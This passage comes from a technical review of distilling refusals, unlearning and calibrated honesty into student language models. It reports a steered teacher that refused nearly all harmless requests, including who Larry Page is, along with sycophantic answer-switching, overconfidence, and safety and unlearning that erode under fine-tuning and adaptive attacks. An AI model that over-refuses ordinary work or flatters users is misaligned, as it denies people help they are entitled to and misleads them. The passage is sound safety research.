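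In runs without the token filter, training on only the first 32 tokens gave most of the gain on ordinary requests, raising Qwen3-1.7B's share of safe replies from 54.4% to 80.3%. Training on 128 tokens gave 84.2%, 512 gave 85.1% and 1,024 gave 82.8%. The early tokens clearly matter most, but these runs do not show that the student has to write them. OPSA improved ordinary refusals in four of its five students. This could count against the other half of the prediction, but OPSA's different loss could also explain it, so the prediction about first tokens remains untested.

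Results under other attacks were mixed. Fu and colleagues tested the five students against three more families of attack, comparing OPSA with ThinkSafe in 15 cases. Attacks succeeded less often on average against OPSA in eight cases, more often in six, and equally often in one. When they counted the requests for which at least one attempt succeeded, OPSA did better in nine cases, worse in five, and the same in one. Liu and colleagues found that on Qwen3-4B, OPSA's student resisted 85.7% of attacks on average, compared with 91.0% for ThinkSafe's student and 75.0% for the untrained model.

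The average success rate across attempts can also understate how vulnerable a student is. In one family of attacks, attempts against the OPSA version of Qwen3-8B succeeded only 0.7% of the time, but at least one of 339 attempts worked for 61.6% of the harmful requests. For the ThinkSafe version, at least one attempt worked for 90.6% of them.

### A student of a teacher that refuses everything

Developers can also build a safety teacher without giving it an instruction. *SafeSteer* (Li, An and colleagues, 2026) did this by adding the model's refusal direction to its activations at one layer, at every token. The resulting teacher refused harmful requests very reliably, but it also refused between 97% and 100% of 805 harmless instructions. One version declined to say who Larry Page is and mentioned hacking and fraud.

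A student that copied this teacher faithfully would refuse everything too. Li and colleagues limited what the student could copy by applying the loss to only 50 tokens of the vocabulary, which they chose before training:

1. The teacher wrote refusals to 160 harmless prompts.
2. At each of the first five to seven tokens, the program listed the 200 tokens whose probability the refusal direction had raised the most.
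3. The program kept the 50 tokens that appeared on these lists most often.

Looking at only the first token produced a list containing openings such as "Sorry". Looking at seven tokens added reasons for refusing, such as "illegal" and "harmful". The student then wrote replies to 100 harmful prompts and trained on those replies with reverse KL, summed over only the chosen tokens.

In one trial, Li and colleagues selected the tokens from replies by the ordinary model rather than the steered teacher, and got mostly formatting tokens such as blank lines. A Llama student trained on those tokens learned to insert paragraph breaks instead of refusing, and the success rate of attacks on it rose from 1% to 75% on one test.

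With the proper list, students became safer and rarely refused harmless instructions:

| Student | Attack success before | Attack success after | Harmless requests refused before | Harmless requests refused after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 2.9% | 0.9% | 2.2% | 4.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4.6% | 1.5% | 1.4% | 2.7% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 5.3% | 4.1% | 2.1% | 2.2% |
| Llama-3-8B | 3.8% | 3.5% | 1.6% | 1.2% |

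The Llama students changed less, perhaps because they trained at a tenth of the Qwen students' learning rate.

The students may have avoided the teacher's over-refusal because they trained only on harmful prompts, and so never practised refusing harmless ones. The short training run, 25 batches of four prompts, may also have helped. A third possible reason is that the shortened loss keeps students from fully copying the teacher's refusals, which is useful here because the teacher refuses too much. As with top-k truncation, a reverse-KL sum that omits the other tokens is not lowest when the student matches the teacher. It stops pushing a chosen token's probability upward at about 37% of the teacher's, so if the teacher gives "cannot" 90%, the loss pushes the student only up to about 33%.

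One result fits this explanation. When Li and colleagues rescaled the 50 probabilities to add up to 1, which removes that limit, three of the four students became even safer, but all four lost general ability. Llama-3.2-3B's score on school mathematics, for example, fell from 72.0% to 48.7%. But they did not measure over-refusal in students trained on the whole vocabulary, so they have not shown that the 50-token limit prevents it. The harmless instructions were also ordinary, so a student might still refuse harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as those in XSTest.

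SafeSteer did not eliminate the safety tax either. With random sampling at the usual temperature of 1, Llama-3.2-3B's score on a harder mathematics test fell from 35.4% to 23.8% after SafeSteer training. Li and colleagues did not train any student on the steered teacher's written refusals, so their results do not establish how much the student-written replies contributed.

These studies also disagree on the best divergence for refusals. Li and colleagues found that students lost more mathematics and coding ability with forward KL than with reverse KL, while Liu and colleagues found forward KL better for both safety and reasoning. Differences between the teachers may explain the conflict. Forward KL pushes the student to cover everything the teacher favours, which is riskier when the teacher refuses harmless questions, such as who Larry Page is.

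### Training for consistency

A model may refuse a plain request for a phishing script but write one when the user presents the request as a scene in a film. Consistency training teaches the model to respond to the altered prompt as it would to the plain one. In the usual version, the model answers the plain prompt once, then trains by SFT to give that answer to the altered prompt.

*On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (Han, Fujimoto and colleagues, 2026) compares this with an on-policy version. In that version, the student replies to the altered prompt, and a frozen copy of the model, which sees only the plain prompt, scores each token with reverse KL. The same model provides the guidance in both versions, so the comparison separates the effect of fixed answers from that of fresh replies, much as ThinkSafe and OPSA do.

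They applied it to three behaviours, using three models for each. The first was sycophancy, which here means adopting a wrong answer because the user suggested it. The average rate was 15.4% before training, 11.2% after SFT and 8.1% after on-policy training. In one example, the SFT student recalled the relevant study of lung cancer, identified the right answer, and then chose the wrong one because the user had attributed it to an expert.

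SFT and on-policy training taught refusals almost equally well on a fixed set of disguised harmful requests. Students complied with 32% to 38% of these requests before training. Afterwards, SFT students complied with 0% to 4% and on-policy students with 0% or 1%. A gap appeared only when an attacker could adapt to each student. On-policy students still complied with at most about 1% of requests, while the average reported for SFT students ranges from 5% to 13% in different parts of the paper.

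The third behaviour was giving an unrequested safety warning, for example that whole cherry tomatoes are a choking hazard for a toddler. Only the teacher had the relevant fact in its prompt. On-policy training did better than SFT in two models and about as well in the third.

The effect on skills varied greatly between models. After the refusal training, scores on mathematics and on following instructions were:

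| Student and test | Before | SFT | On-policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, mathematics | 89.2% | 87.6% | 88.6% |
| Qwen3-4B, instructions | 84.3% | 45.3% | 68.4% |
| Qwen3-8B, mathematics | 80.8% | 57.4% | 59.2% |
| Qwen3-8B, instructions | 84.1% | 76.9% | 76.2% |
| gpt-oss-20b, mathematics | 90.6% | 6.8% | 88.4% |
| gpt-oss-20b, instructions | 74.1% | 10.2% | 62.1% |

Much of the damage to gpt-oss-20b after SFT could be due to the learning rate, which was ten times higher for SFT than for on-policy training in all the refusal runs. Piskorz and colleagues found that a fivefold increase was enough to cause most of the forgetting in their experiments. The collapse is therefore weaker evidence for on-policy training than it appears. That student's perfect record against the adaptive attacker is also less impressive, because a model that can barely do mathematics may be unable to give useful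 harmful answers either. Qwen3-8B lost more than 20 points in mathematics with both methods, so training on its own replies did not prevent the loss.

The sycophancy result is more convincing than the skills result because both methods used the same training prompts and the SFT learning rate was only twice the on-policy one. The two methods still used different losses, as ThinkSafe and OPSA did. In the safety-warning runs, the on-policy learning rate was instead the higher one for two of the three models, at ten times the SFT rate.

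Han and colleagues come closest to measuring refusals, honesty and skills under both regimes with one teacher. They tested skills after every run and measured sycophancy, which is at least related to honesty. But they trained a separate student for each behaviour and did not test whether a student that had learned to refuse also became less sycophantic, or the reverse. They trained versions of Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b for each behaviour, so running the sycophancy tests on the refusal students and the refusal tests on the sycophancy students would supply part of the missing comparison without any new training.

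## Whether distilled refusals outlast later fine-tuning

Shang and colleagues tested whether distilled refusals persist by comparing their student models before and after fine-tuning on school mathematics. Two models that looked almost equally safe before the fine-tuning differed widely in safety afterwards.

### A teacher with safety built into its pretraining

Models acquire most of their knowledge in pretraining, when they learn to predict huge amounts of ordinary text. Conventional safety training comes later and uses much less data. *Safety Pretraining* (Maini, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) moved part of the safety training into pretraining. The researchers scored web pages for harm from 0 to 5 and had a language model rewrite those that scored 1 to 3 with context and warnings. In one example, a page about a postcard of a 1920 lynching became a conversation in which a parent explains the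 picture to a child. The researchers turned the worst pages into dialogues in which an assistant refuses a harmful request, and into articles about why the behaviour is wrong. Their model, SafeLM, has 1.7 billion parameters.

To see which ingredients mattered, they pretrained models on different data, gave them all conventional safety training, and then fine-tuned them on mathematics:

| Pretraining data | Attack success rate after mathematics |
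|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 38.8% |
| Only the safest web text | 43.8% |
| Safest text and rewritten pages | 33.6% |
| The same, with refusal dialogues | 25.1% |
| The same, with moral education | 20.0% |

Leaving out harmful text made refusals less durable, perhaps because the model never learned how to respond to it. Adding a special tag to harmful passages during pretraining cut the rate further, to about 8%, compared with about 30% when the tag was introduced only after pretraining.

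More safety data did not always make refusals last longer. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) found that, with ordinary sampling, refusals held up best after training on mathematics when the safety data was introduced about 20% of the way through pretraining rather than at the start.

### Two students that looked equally safe

Safety pretraining is expensive, and SafeLM is a weak model. Even after instruction training, it scored only 26.6% on MMLU, where guessing gives 25%. Shang and colleagues wanted to transfer SafeLM's durable refusals, but not its weaknesses, to a student with ordinary pretraining. They chose SmolLM2-1.7B, which has the same size and architecture as SafeLM.

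The on-policy student wrote two replies of up to 256 tokens to each prompt, and SafeLM scored them. The off-policy student trained on SafeLM's replies. Both also trained on ordinary chat and conventional safety examples, which carried 30% of the weight in the loss. Another student had only this conventional training. The last row of the table is a control in which the student trained on its own replies, but its teacher had conventional safety training instead of safety pretraining. The attack success rates are averages over four collections of harmful requests, and ability is the average score on four general benchmarks before the mathematics training:

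| Model | Before mathematics | After mathematics | Ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeLM, with conventional safety training added | 0.16% | 0.80% | 27.4% |
| On-policy student of SafeLM | 0.16% | 5.16% | 48.2% |
| Off-policy student of SafeLM | 0.31% | 15.47% | 46.5% |
| Conventional safety training alone | 2.58% | 14.16% | 48.0% |
| On-policy student of a conventionally trained teacher | 1.78% | 15.82% | 48.1% |

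Before the mathematics training, neither of SafeLM's students complied with any request in three of the four collections. On the fourth, HarmBench, they complied with 0.62% and 1.25% of requests. These percentages fit a set of 320 requests, so the students differed by two requests. After the training, the off-policy student complied three times as often as the other on average. Its compliance rate was higher on all four collections, by a factor of ten on AdvBench and less than two on HarmBench.

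The first test could easily have missed a difference between them, because Shang and colleagues always took the model's most probable token. Suppose one student assigns a probability of 90% to "Sorry" as its first token and 10% to "Here", while another assigns 99.9% and 0.1%. Both always refuse in this test. If fine-tuning then raises the logit of "Here" by 4, the first student's probability of "Sorry" falls to 14% and it complies, while the second's falls only to 95% and it still refuses. A developer might therefore learn more about durability by measuring the probability of refusal than by counting refusals.

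The students' ranking is more informative than their exact rates. Maini and colleagues found that a model with ordinary pretraining and conventional safety training complied with 38.8% of requests after mathematics training, compared with 14.16% here. Both groups used the same four collections, so the difference probably comes from how they fine-tuned the models and sampled their replies.

### What made the refusals last

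On-policy training was not enough. The control student also trained on its own replies but ended up slightly less safe than the student with conventional training alone. Other ways of adding safety after pretraining can be just as fragile. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) made a model safer by fine-tuning it with the help of probes, which are detectors that read its activations. The improvement did not survive fine-tuning on 400 harmless conversations.

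A safety-pretrained teacher was not enough to make refusals durable either, since the off-policy student had one. Shang and colleagues conclude that durable refusals require both such a teacher and on-policy training. But their on-policy student trained with reverse KL and their off-policy student with forward KL, which could explain some or all of the gap in durability.

Student-written text could still matter, because it gives the student practice at stopping after a harmful opening, and later mathematics training may make such openings more likely. Akhondzadeh, Zargarbashi and Bojchevski (2026) proved in *Adversarial Self-Distillation* that two models can fit the same fixed refusals equally well even if one always recovers from a compliant opening and the other never does. The proof treats each prefix separately, whereas real models use the same weights for every prefix.

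The on-policy student made mistakes of this kind during training. After 250 steps, when asked for tools to collect email addresses, it apologised but offered information about some popular tools. After 500 steps, it refused without recommending any. SafeLM could correct the first reply directly because the student had written it.

But reverse KL could also make refusals more durable. Suppose a student already begins with "Sorry" 99% of the time and "Here" 1% of the time, while its teacher gives "Here" a probability of only 0.01%. The gradient that pushes "Here" down is 0.046 with reverse KL and 0.0099 with forward KL. Reverse KL therefore pushes about 4.6 times as hard to widen the already large margin between "Sorry" and "Here", and a wider margin can withstand more fine-tuning.

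An experiment would separate the two explanations if it trained one student on its own replies with forward KL and another on SafeLM's replies with reverse KL. Training each student several times would also help, since Shang and colleagues report no repeat runs.

How long refusals last may also depend on their wording. *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* reports that models learn fixed refusals much as they learn arbitrary fixed sentences, and then lose them quickly. The researchers trained Llama 3 8B on different kinds of safe answers, then on 10,000 ordinary instructions. During this second stage, the share of harmful replies rose from 41.9% to 79.8% in models trained on fixed refusals, and from 35.1% to 60.6% in models trained on answers that explained the harm in each request. Answers to which the original model assigned higher probability also tended to last longer, with correlations of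 0.49 to 0.67 within each setting but only 0.28 across all settings.

On-policy refusals might last because they are in the student's own words, but the student of the conventionally trained teacher also trained on its own words, and its refusals did not last. In another experiment in *When Safety Becomes An Outlier*, the final rate of harmful replies was only 2 to 4 points lower with preference training on answers sampled from the model itself than with training on a ready-made dataset.

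All of the evidence that distilled refusals survive later fine-tuning comes from one teacher model, SafeLM. *Beyond Safe Data* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes SafeLM as the only publicly available safety-pretrained model, and its results suggest that another such model might have less refusal behaviour to pass on. Li, Tang and colleagues pretrained small models on invented medical facts, with the harmful examples rewritten as warnings. After harmless fine-tuning, attacks on these models still succeeded 62.0% of the time.

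### Larger students and harmful data

SafeLM could also teach larger models from another family, Llama, though less effectively. The two families split text into tokens differently. "Ammonium", for example, is one token for SafeLM and two for Llama. Shang and colleagues therefore compared the models' probabilities over stretches of the same text. They used the Jensen–Shannon divergence for tokens that both vocabularies share, and a cruder comparison of sorted probabilities for the rest.

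| Student | Training | Before mathematics | After mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | Conventional safety training | 0.55% | 18.74% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | On-policy, with SafeLM as teacher | 1.70% | 11.57% |
| Llama 3 8B | Conventional safety training | 0.47% | 16.66% |
| Llama 3 8B | On-policy, with SafeLM as teacher | 0.44% | 11.86% |

These students did not use reverse KL, so a student can gain some durability without it. But the researchers trained no off-policy Llama students, so the results don't show whether student-written text was necessary. The evidence for the 8-billion-parameter student is also weak. Nearly all of its advantage came from one collection, where it complied with 10% of requests, compared with 28% for the conventionally trained model. On another, it did slightly worse, at 18% compared with 15%.

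The tokens had to be matched correctly. When the researchers paired them only by position, the smaller Llama student complied with 23.58% of requests after mathematics training, more than it did without distillation. The conventional examples also helped. Without them, the smaller student's attack success rate rose by 13.49 points instead of 9.87.

Distilling SafeLM, a text-only model, also helped a model that reads images keep more of its refusals after fine-tuning. Shang and colleagues used text prompts to distill SafeLM into a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model that already had safety training for images. Before fine-tuning, the model complied with no harmful requests, with or without distillation. After fine-tuning on science questions, it complied with 8.82% of harmful requests with distillation and 33.26% without it.

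The on-policy SmolLM2 student's advantage over the conventionally trained one faded when the researchers replaced part of the mathematics data with harmful questions and answers. With mathematics alone, the on-policy student complied with 21.4% of requests and the conventional one with 38.4%. These rates are higher than the earlier ones because the researchers used new test questions and a different judge. With 10% harmful data, the rates were 51.0% and 57.4%, and from 20% upward the two students were about equally unsafe. SafeLM, the teacher, complied with only 23.2% of requests at 20% harmful data and 40.8% at 40%, so the on-policy student had inherited only part of this resistance.

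### Forgetting dangerous knowledge

Developers can also use distillation to make a model forget dangerous knowledge, and later training can undo that too. To test this, Shang and colleagues used a teacher from the Deep Ignorance project, whose developers had removed hazardous biology from the pretraining data. Leaving out harmful text had made refusals less durable, because a model needs to recognise harm in order to refuse. It suits forgetting, however, because a model cannot output facts it never learned.

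The student, Zephyr-7B, had learned the biology in ordinary pretraining. After on-policy distillation, it answered 31.32% of the hazardous questions correctly, where guessing gives 25%. Later training on mathematics raised this only to 31.97%. The score of a copy of Zephyr treated with RMU, a standard unlearning method that disrupts a model's activations on hazardous text, rose from 28.07% to 36.25%. However, the distilled student was worse at general tasks, averaging 51.4% compared with the RMU copy's 56.9%. The comparison leaves out the original Zephyr's score, so it doesn't show how much hazardous knowledge either version lost.

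Mathematics problems contain no hazardous biology, so this was a mild test. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) ran a harsher test by training models on the forgotten material itself. They built small language models and treated Korean as the knowledge to remove. The teacher was trained only on English. One student started from weights already trained on Korean, and the other from random weights. Both were trained with forward KL on the same fixed text until they matched the teacher almost perfectly.

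Lee and colleagues then trained both students on Korean for up to 500 steps, trying ten learning rates and reporting the one that restored the most knowledge. The student that had once known Korean relearned it quickly, while the one with random starting weights learned about as slowly as the teacher. An experiment with multiplication and division gave the same pattern. A student can therefore match a teacher that lacks some knowledge and still keep much of what it needs to relearn it. Zephyr also started with the knowledge it was supposed to forget, so training it on biology might quickly restore that knowledge.

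These results also show that forgetting can last without student-written text, though such text may still be useful. *CUSE* (2026) trains a model on its own current answers because, as its weights change, the model can begin to reveal the forgotten material in new ways that fixed answers miss.

A model may not always need fresh weights to resist relearning. *SHRED* (2026) reports that a model resisted it after training on an altered version of its own predictions. In *Robust MLLM Unlearning via Visual Knowledge Distillation* (2025), retraining on 20% of the forgotten visual data raised accuracy on it only from 29.3% to 30.6%. These studies used different attacks, though, and a model that resists one may not resist another.

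Because training from random weights is expensive, Lee and colleagues also tried a compromise. They first applied an ordinary unlearning method to a model, then damaged a copy of its weights $\theta$ with random noise $N$:

$$\theta_{\text{damaged}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta + \alpha\beta N$$

$\alpha$ sets how much of the original weights to replace, and $\beta$ sets the size of the noise. They then repaired the damaged copy by distilling the undamaged model into it. A larger $\alpha$ made the forgotten knowledge harder to recover but required more repair. At the strongest setting, the small models resisted relearning as well as models retrained without the unwanted material, with 60–80% of the computation that retraining took. The method worked less well on Gemma 2 2B, where the researchers were limited to repairing the model with 0.015% as much text as its original pretraining used. With $\beta$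 set to zero, an $\alpha$ of 0.25 lowered its MMLU score from 55% to 49%, and an $\alpha$ of 0.6 lowered it to 25%, no better than guessing.

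## Honesty, confidence and admitting ignorance

A student can safely copy a teacher's refusals word for word, because a request for a phishing email is harmful whichever model receives it. But "I don't know" is honest only from a model that doesn't know, and a teacher usually knows more than its student. A student that admits ignorance only where its teacher does will therefore do so too rarely.

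Honesty also covers several behaviours, and a student can show one without the others. Suppose a user asks when a little-known bridge opened, and the student gives the right year, 1874, in 3 attempts out of 10. Its answer is truthful if it says 1874, even if it is right by luck and far too confident. It is calibrated if it states a confidence of about 30% on questions like this one, even though it is usually wrong. It admits ignorance if it says it isn't sure or abstains (declines to answer). It deceives if it tries to make the user believe something it has reason to think false, for example by claiming to have looked the year up.

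### Copying a better-informed teacher

In off-policy distillation, a student that trains on the teacher's reply "The bridge opened in 1874" may memorise the year. But thousands of such replies also teach it to answer questions about obscure dates with a year, without expressing doubt. When a user asks about another bridge, the student may give a year whether or not it has learned the correct one.

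*The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande et al., 2023) provided early evidence that style transfers more easily than knowledge. Gudibande and colleagues fine-tuned open models on ChatGPT's answers. Human raters judged the models' answers competitive with ChatGPT's, but targeted tests showed little improvement on tasks that the training data didn't cover well. Song and Zheng cite this work as a warning that a student can closely imitate a teacher's answer style and still lack the teacher's competence.

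Gekhman and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, tested the effect of unfamiliar facts more directly. They fine-tuned a model on a mix of facts it already knew and facts it didn't. It learned the unfamiliar facts more slowly, and as it learned them, it made more mistakes about facts it already knew. Stopping training early avoided most of this harm. The experiment had no teacher model, but a better-informed teacher's answers would contain many facts unfamiliar to the student.

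More recently, Zhan, Jing and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Distillation Traps and Guards* that reinforcement learning rewards teachers for guessing, and that distillation passes the resulting overconfidence on to students, where it shows up as made-up facts. Their evidence is weak because they saw these errors in students whose teachers they had deliberately made hard to learn from. One such student's score on a test of common sense fell from 74% to 26%, so almost any behaviour might have broken down.

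One remedy is to base the training answers on what the student knows. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) describes R-Tuning, in which the model first answers each question. The training answer then ends with a statement that the model is sure if it answered correctly, or unsure if it didn't. The same dataset therefore produces different training text for different students, unlike a fixed set of teacher answers.

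The developer still has to decide what counts as knowing an answer. R-Tuning would probably mark the bridge question as "unsure", since the student's usual answer is wrong. *REIN* (2026), which uses reinforcement learning rather than distillation, counts a question as answerable if at least one of several sampled answers is correct, and penalises abstaining on it. With eight samples, it would count the bridge question as answerable 94% of the time. The choice matters because, as *Purging the Gray Zone* (2026) notes, training models to abstain can leave them too cautious or too ready to make things up.

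### When the student writes and the teacher scores

On-policy distillation doesn't remove the problem, because the teacher still scores the student's text using its own knowledge. It could make the problem worse. Suppose the student begins its answer to the bridge question with "Unsure" half the time, while the teacher, which has learned the year, would do so only 2% of the time. Each time the student writes that word, the word's score is log(0.02/0.50), or about −3.2, so training directly discourages an honest admission of ignorance.

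Student-written text lets the teacher correct false statements. If the student writes that a bridge opened in "1912", a teacher that has learned the correct year will give "1912" a low probability. But it will give the high probability to "1874", not to an expression of doubt. The student may learn the right year for this bridge, or at least stop generating "1912", without learning to admit ignorance about other bridges.

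The correction is also weakest when the student is most confident. Cao, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Bernoulli On-Policy Distillation*, show that when training scores only the token the student wrote, the push on that token's logit is

$$\left(\log\frac{q}{\pi}\right)(1-\pi)$$

where $q$ is the teacher's probability for the token and $\pi$ is the student's. Suppose the teacher gives "1912" a probability of 10%. If the student gives it 60%, writing it produces a downward push of 0.72. If the student gives it 99%, the push is only 0.023, about 31 times weaker, although the second student is more badly mistaken.

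In one run by Cao and colleagues, tokens to which the student gave more than 90% probability made up about 72% of its text but received only 2.4% of the total gradient. The teacher and student agree on many of these tokens, so some of the imbalance is harmless. To strengthen the correction where the two models disagree, the researchers replaced the push with the plain difference $q-\pi$. On a mathematics test, this gave higher accuracy and lower calibration error than the standard method. But they measured confidence by how many of eight sampled answers agreed, so the result doesn't show that the student would describe its confidence accurately to a user.

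Distillation from a teacher can also favour a false answer over a true one. Zhan and colleagues compared right and wrong answers that the same student had given to the same question. The wrong answer had the lower distillation loss for 22% to 66% of prompts, depending on the models and the test. On superGPQA, a difficult test of knowledge, the rate for Qwen teachers rose from 60% with 8 billion parameters to 66% with 32 billion. However, their loss adds up over all the tokens in an answer, so a short wrong answer can have a lower loss than a long right one just because it is shorter.

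On-policy distillation can teach a student to abstain when both models have the same information. Hou, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive On-Policy Distillation via Dual-Branch Supervision*, used SQuAD2.0, a reading test in which some questions have no answer in the accompanying passage. The table shows how often each model correctly abstained:

| Model | Qwen3 | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Student before training | 55.7% | 46.2% |
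| Teacher | 62.3% | 69.5% |
| Student, forward KL | 69.9% | 68.2% |
| Student, reverse KL | 63.1% | 68.7% |

The share of questions the students answered exactly right also rose, so they had not simply become more likely to abstain. With forward KL, for example, the Qwen student's share went from 60.1% to 71.4%. But when a passage doesn't contain the answer, no reader can find it there, so the teacher's "no answer" was also right for the student. The bridge question is harder to teach this way because the teacher and student know different things. Hou and colleagues also didn't train any student on teacher-written answers, so the gain may not depend on who wrote the text.

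### A teacher that has seen the answer

The difference in knowledge between teacher and student is greatest in self-distillation with a privileged teacher, whose prompt contains the solution. In *The Illusion of Certainty*, Zhang and colleagues had models end each answer with their confidence, such as "Confidence: 0.85", and tested how distillation affects that number when it is applied to the whole answer, including the number.

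Let $\mu(x)$ be the probability that the student answers question $x$ correctly. This is what a calibrated student should state. Let $\mu_T(x,z)$ be the same probability for the teacher, which also sees hidden text $z$. The student can't reproduce $\mu_T$ exactly, because it depends on text that the student never sees. Under squared error, even the best guess from $x$ alone leaves an average error of

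$$\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(\mu_T(x,z)\mid x)\big] > 0$$

This error alone need not make the student overconfident. If helpful and unhelpful hidden texts balanced out, the best guess would be $\mu(x)$ itself, and the student would be calibrated. The bias comes from how developers choose the hidden text. They supply correct solutions and good demonstrations because these raise the teacher's success rate, so

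$$\mathbb{E}\big[\mu_T(x,z)-\mu(x)\big] > 0$$

and a student that learns the teacher's average confidence will overestimate its own.

Zhang and colleagues also prove that informative hidden text makes the teacher's answers less varied on average. In the bridge example, suppose the student says 1874 in 30% of its attempts and each of seven wrong years in 10%. The entropy of its answers is about 2.0. If a teacher that has seen the answer says 1874 in 95% of its attempts and one wrong year in the other 5%, its entropy is about 0.2. Copying the teacher therefore pushes the student to sound more certain of the year than it is.

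If the student learns to state 0.95 confidence but still gets the bridge question right only 3 times in 10, it overstates its chances by 65 percentage points. Its average Brier score, where lower is better, is 0.3 × 0.05² + 0.7 × 0.95², or 0.63. Stating 0.3 every time would have given a score of 0.21.

Giving the teacher the answer doesn't have to cause this error. If the teacher used the answer to mark each attempt, it would favour a confidence near 1 after the three right answers and near 0 after the seven wrong ones, averaging about 0.3. But the solution in the teacher's prompt came with a stated confidence near 1.0, and the teacher tended to favour that number for the student's answer too.

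The experiments covered science questions and tool use with two models, Qwen3-8B and Olmo-3-7B. The table shows accuracy followed by average stated confidence for students trained with SDFT, the self-distillation method that had reduced forgetting in earlier experiments:

| Model and task | Before | SDFT | SDFT with the repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, science | 31.0% / 89.7% | 49.1% / 97.2% | 50.0% / 38.2% |
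| Qwen, tool use | 64.7% / 97.1% | 67.6% / 99.6% | 70.6% / 69.9% |
| Olmo, science | 33.8% / 83.1% | 45.2% / 88.2% | 44.8% / 52.9% |
| Olmo, tool use | 54.4% / 91.1% | 67.6% / 98.1% | 72.1% / 89.1% |

Zhang and colleagues' results support a weaker claim than their conclusion that distillation makes overconfidence worse. Stated confidence rose in all four cases, but accuracy rose more, so the gap between them narrowed. For Qwen on science, it fell from 58.7 to 48.1 points. Expected calibration error also fell slightly in all four cases. The clearest harm was to the ranking of right answers above wrong ones, which worsened for Qwen on tool use and for Olmo on science but improved in the other two cases.

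Overconfidence does not require a privileged teacher either. The researchers also compared SDPO, the method from *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, with ordinary reinforcement learning, which has no teacher. Calibration error was higher after ordinary reinforcement learning in three of the four cases, including tool use with Qwen (0.304, compared with 0.298 for SDPO).

The repair replaces the teacher's confidence with the student's measured success rate:

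1. The student answers the question several times, and a program marks each answer.
2. The program computes the share of correct answers, such as 3 out of 10.
3. It writes "Confidence: 0.3" at the end of a student answer, in place of the student's own number.
4. It makes the same change to the confidence in the teacher's hidden text.
5. Both models score the edited answer, and the student trains with the usual distillation loss.

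The teacher still guides the reasoning, but the confidence now comes from the student's own record. Eight attempts were enough in practice. The rate measured from eight attempts at the bridge question can't be exactly 0.3 and will most often be 2/8 or 3/8, but it averages 0.3 over many measurements. A single attempt would give a target of either 0 or 1.

Calibration improved in every case without a consistent loss of accuracy. Qwen's calibration error on science questions fell from 0.486 to 0.266, and its ranking measure on tool use rose from 0.085 to 0.555. The improvement partly carried over to a new subject. After training on tool use, Qwen had a calibration error on chemistry questions of 0.599 with ordinary SDFT and 0.358 with the repair. Still, Qwen became underconfident on science, and Olmo stayed overconfident on tool use.

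The repair gives every attempt at a question the same target confidence. The student states a confidence of 0.3 for the bridge question both when it answers 1874 and when it answers 1912, so it learns which questions it finds hard, but not which of its attempts went wrong. The method also works best where a program can mark the answers. For open-ended questions, Zhang and colleagues suggest using the agreement between answers instead, but a student that repeats the same mistake would then look reliable.

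None of these students trained on answers the teacher wrote. Those answers would also end with a confidence near 1.0, so training on them, known as off-policy distillation, might cause the same overconfidence. A confidence estimate that suits a teacher may also be too optimistic for a weaker student. Lin and colleagues found no test of whether on-policy distillation reduces this mismatch in agents, which are models that carry out tasks over many steps.

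### Losing the habit of doubt

Reasoning models often express doubt while they work, with words such as "wait" or "maybe", and this can lead them to catch a mistake. In *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) counted how often a 7-billion-parameter model used ten such words in its answers to 100 mathematics problems. The model used them 182.5 times per answer without a solution in its prompt, and 8.8 times with a full solution. Much of the drop came from shorter answers, which averaged 1,873 tokens instead of 13,054, but the rate also fell, from about 14 per thousand tokens to 5.

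They then fine-tuned the model on 800 of its own correct answers. When it had written those answers without help, its AIME 2024 score fell slightly, from 54.8% to 51.0%. The score fell to 20.2% when the model had been able to see the solution while writing them, because those answers taught it to reason as if it already knew the solution.

On-policy training still lowered the AIME score by about 40% when the teacher, a copy of the student that had seen the full solution, scored text the student wrote. The drop was smaller when the teacher saw the final write-up without the long reasoning behind it. If the 40% is a share of the original score, the on-policy drop was also smaller than the off-policy drop of 63%. But the off-policy student trained on 800 fixed answers, while the on-policy student drew on about 14,000 problems, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of who wrote the text.

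The on-policy student lost expressions of doubt even though it trained with reverse KL. Piskorz and colleagues had found that reverse KL on student-written text kept a student from copying its teacher's Spanish. One possible reason for the difference is that once a response is in English, it will very likely continue in English, whereas "wait" is optional at every step. The student also used words like "wait" often before training, so reverse KL had many to suppress.

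Two other tests suggest that losing these words causes some of the harm. Kim and colleagues penalised the words during ordinary reinforcement learning, with no teacher, and the model again wrote shorter answers and scored lower, though the drop was smaller. In *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* (2026), researchers told models to reason without expressing doubt, then fine-tuned them on 800 of the resulting correct answers. The models became less likely to correct themselves. The instruction contained no solutions, so this test comes closer to isolating the effect of removing expressions of doubt.

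Expressing less doubt does not always make a model less accurate. Self-distillation also shortened answers to chemistry questions, but it improved accuracy on them. Kim and colleagues attribute this to the chemistry data having only six main types of problem, the same types that appeared in the test. Doubt seems to matter more on unfamiliar problems. However, these experiments measured accuracy, not whether the model tells users when it is unsure. A model can write "wait" many times in its reasoning and still give the user a confident wrong answer.

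### Leaving out the doubtful parts

A model that is unsure about one detail can leave it out and still answer the rest of the question, for example by describing a bridge without saying when it was built. Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Only Say What You Know*, trained models to do this in long answers. They checked the claims in each step of a model's reasoning against search results and labelled the step reliable or unreliable. GPT-5 then rewrote the final answer to remove or soften anything that rested on unreliable steps. In a sample of 1,000 answers, the share of supported claims rose from 67.8% to 79.8%.

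The models first learned from these labelled examples with SFT. Two of them then went through on-policy distillation with reverse KL and a stronger teacher. The table shows average scores on five tests of factual accuracy:

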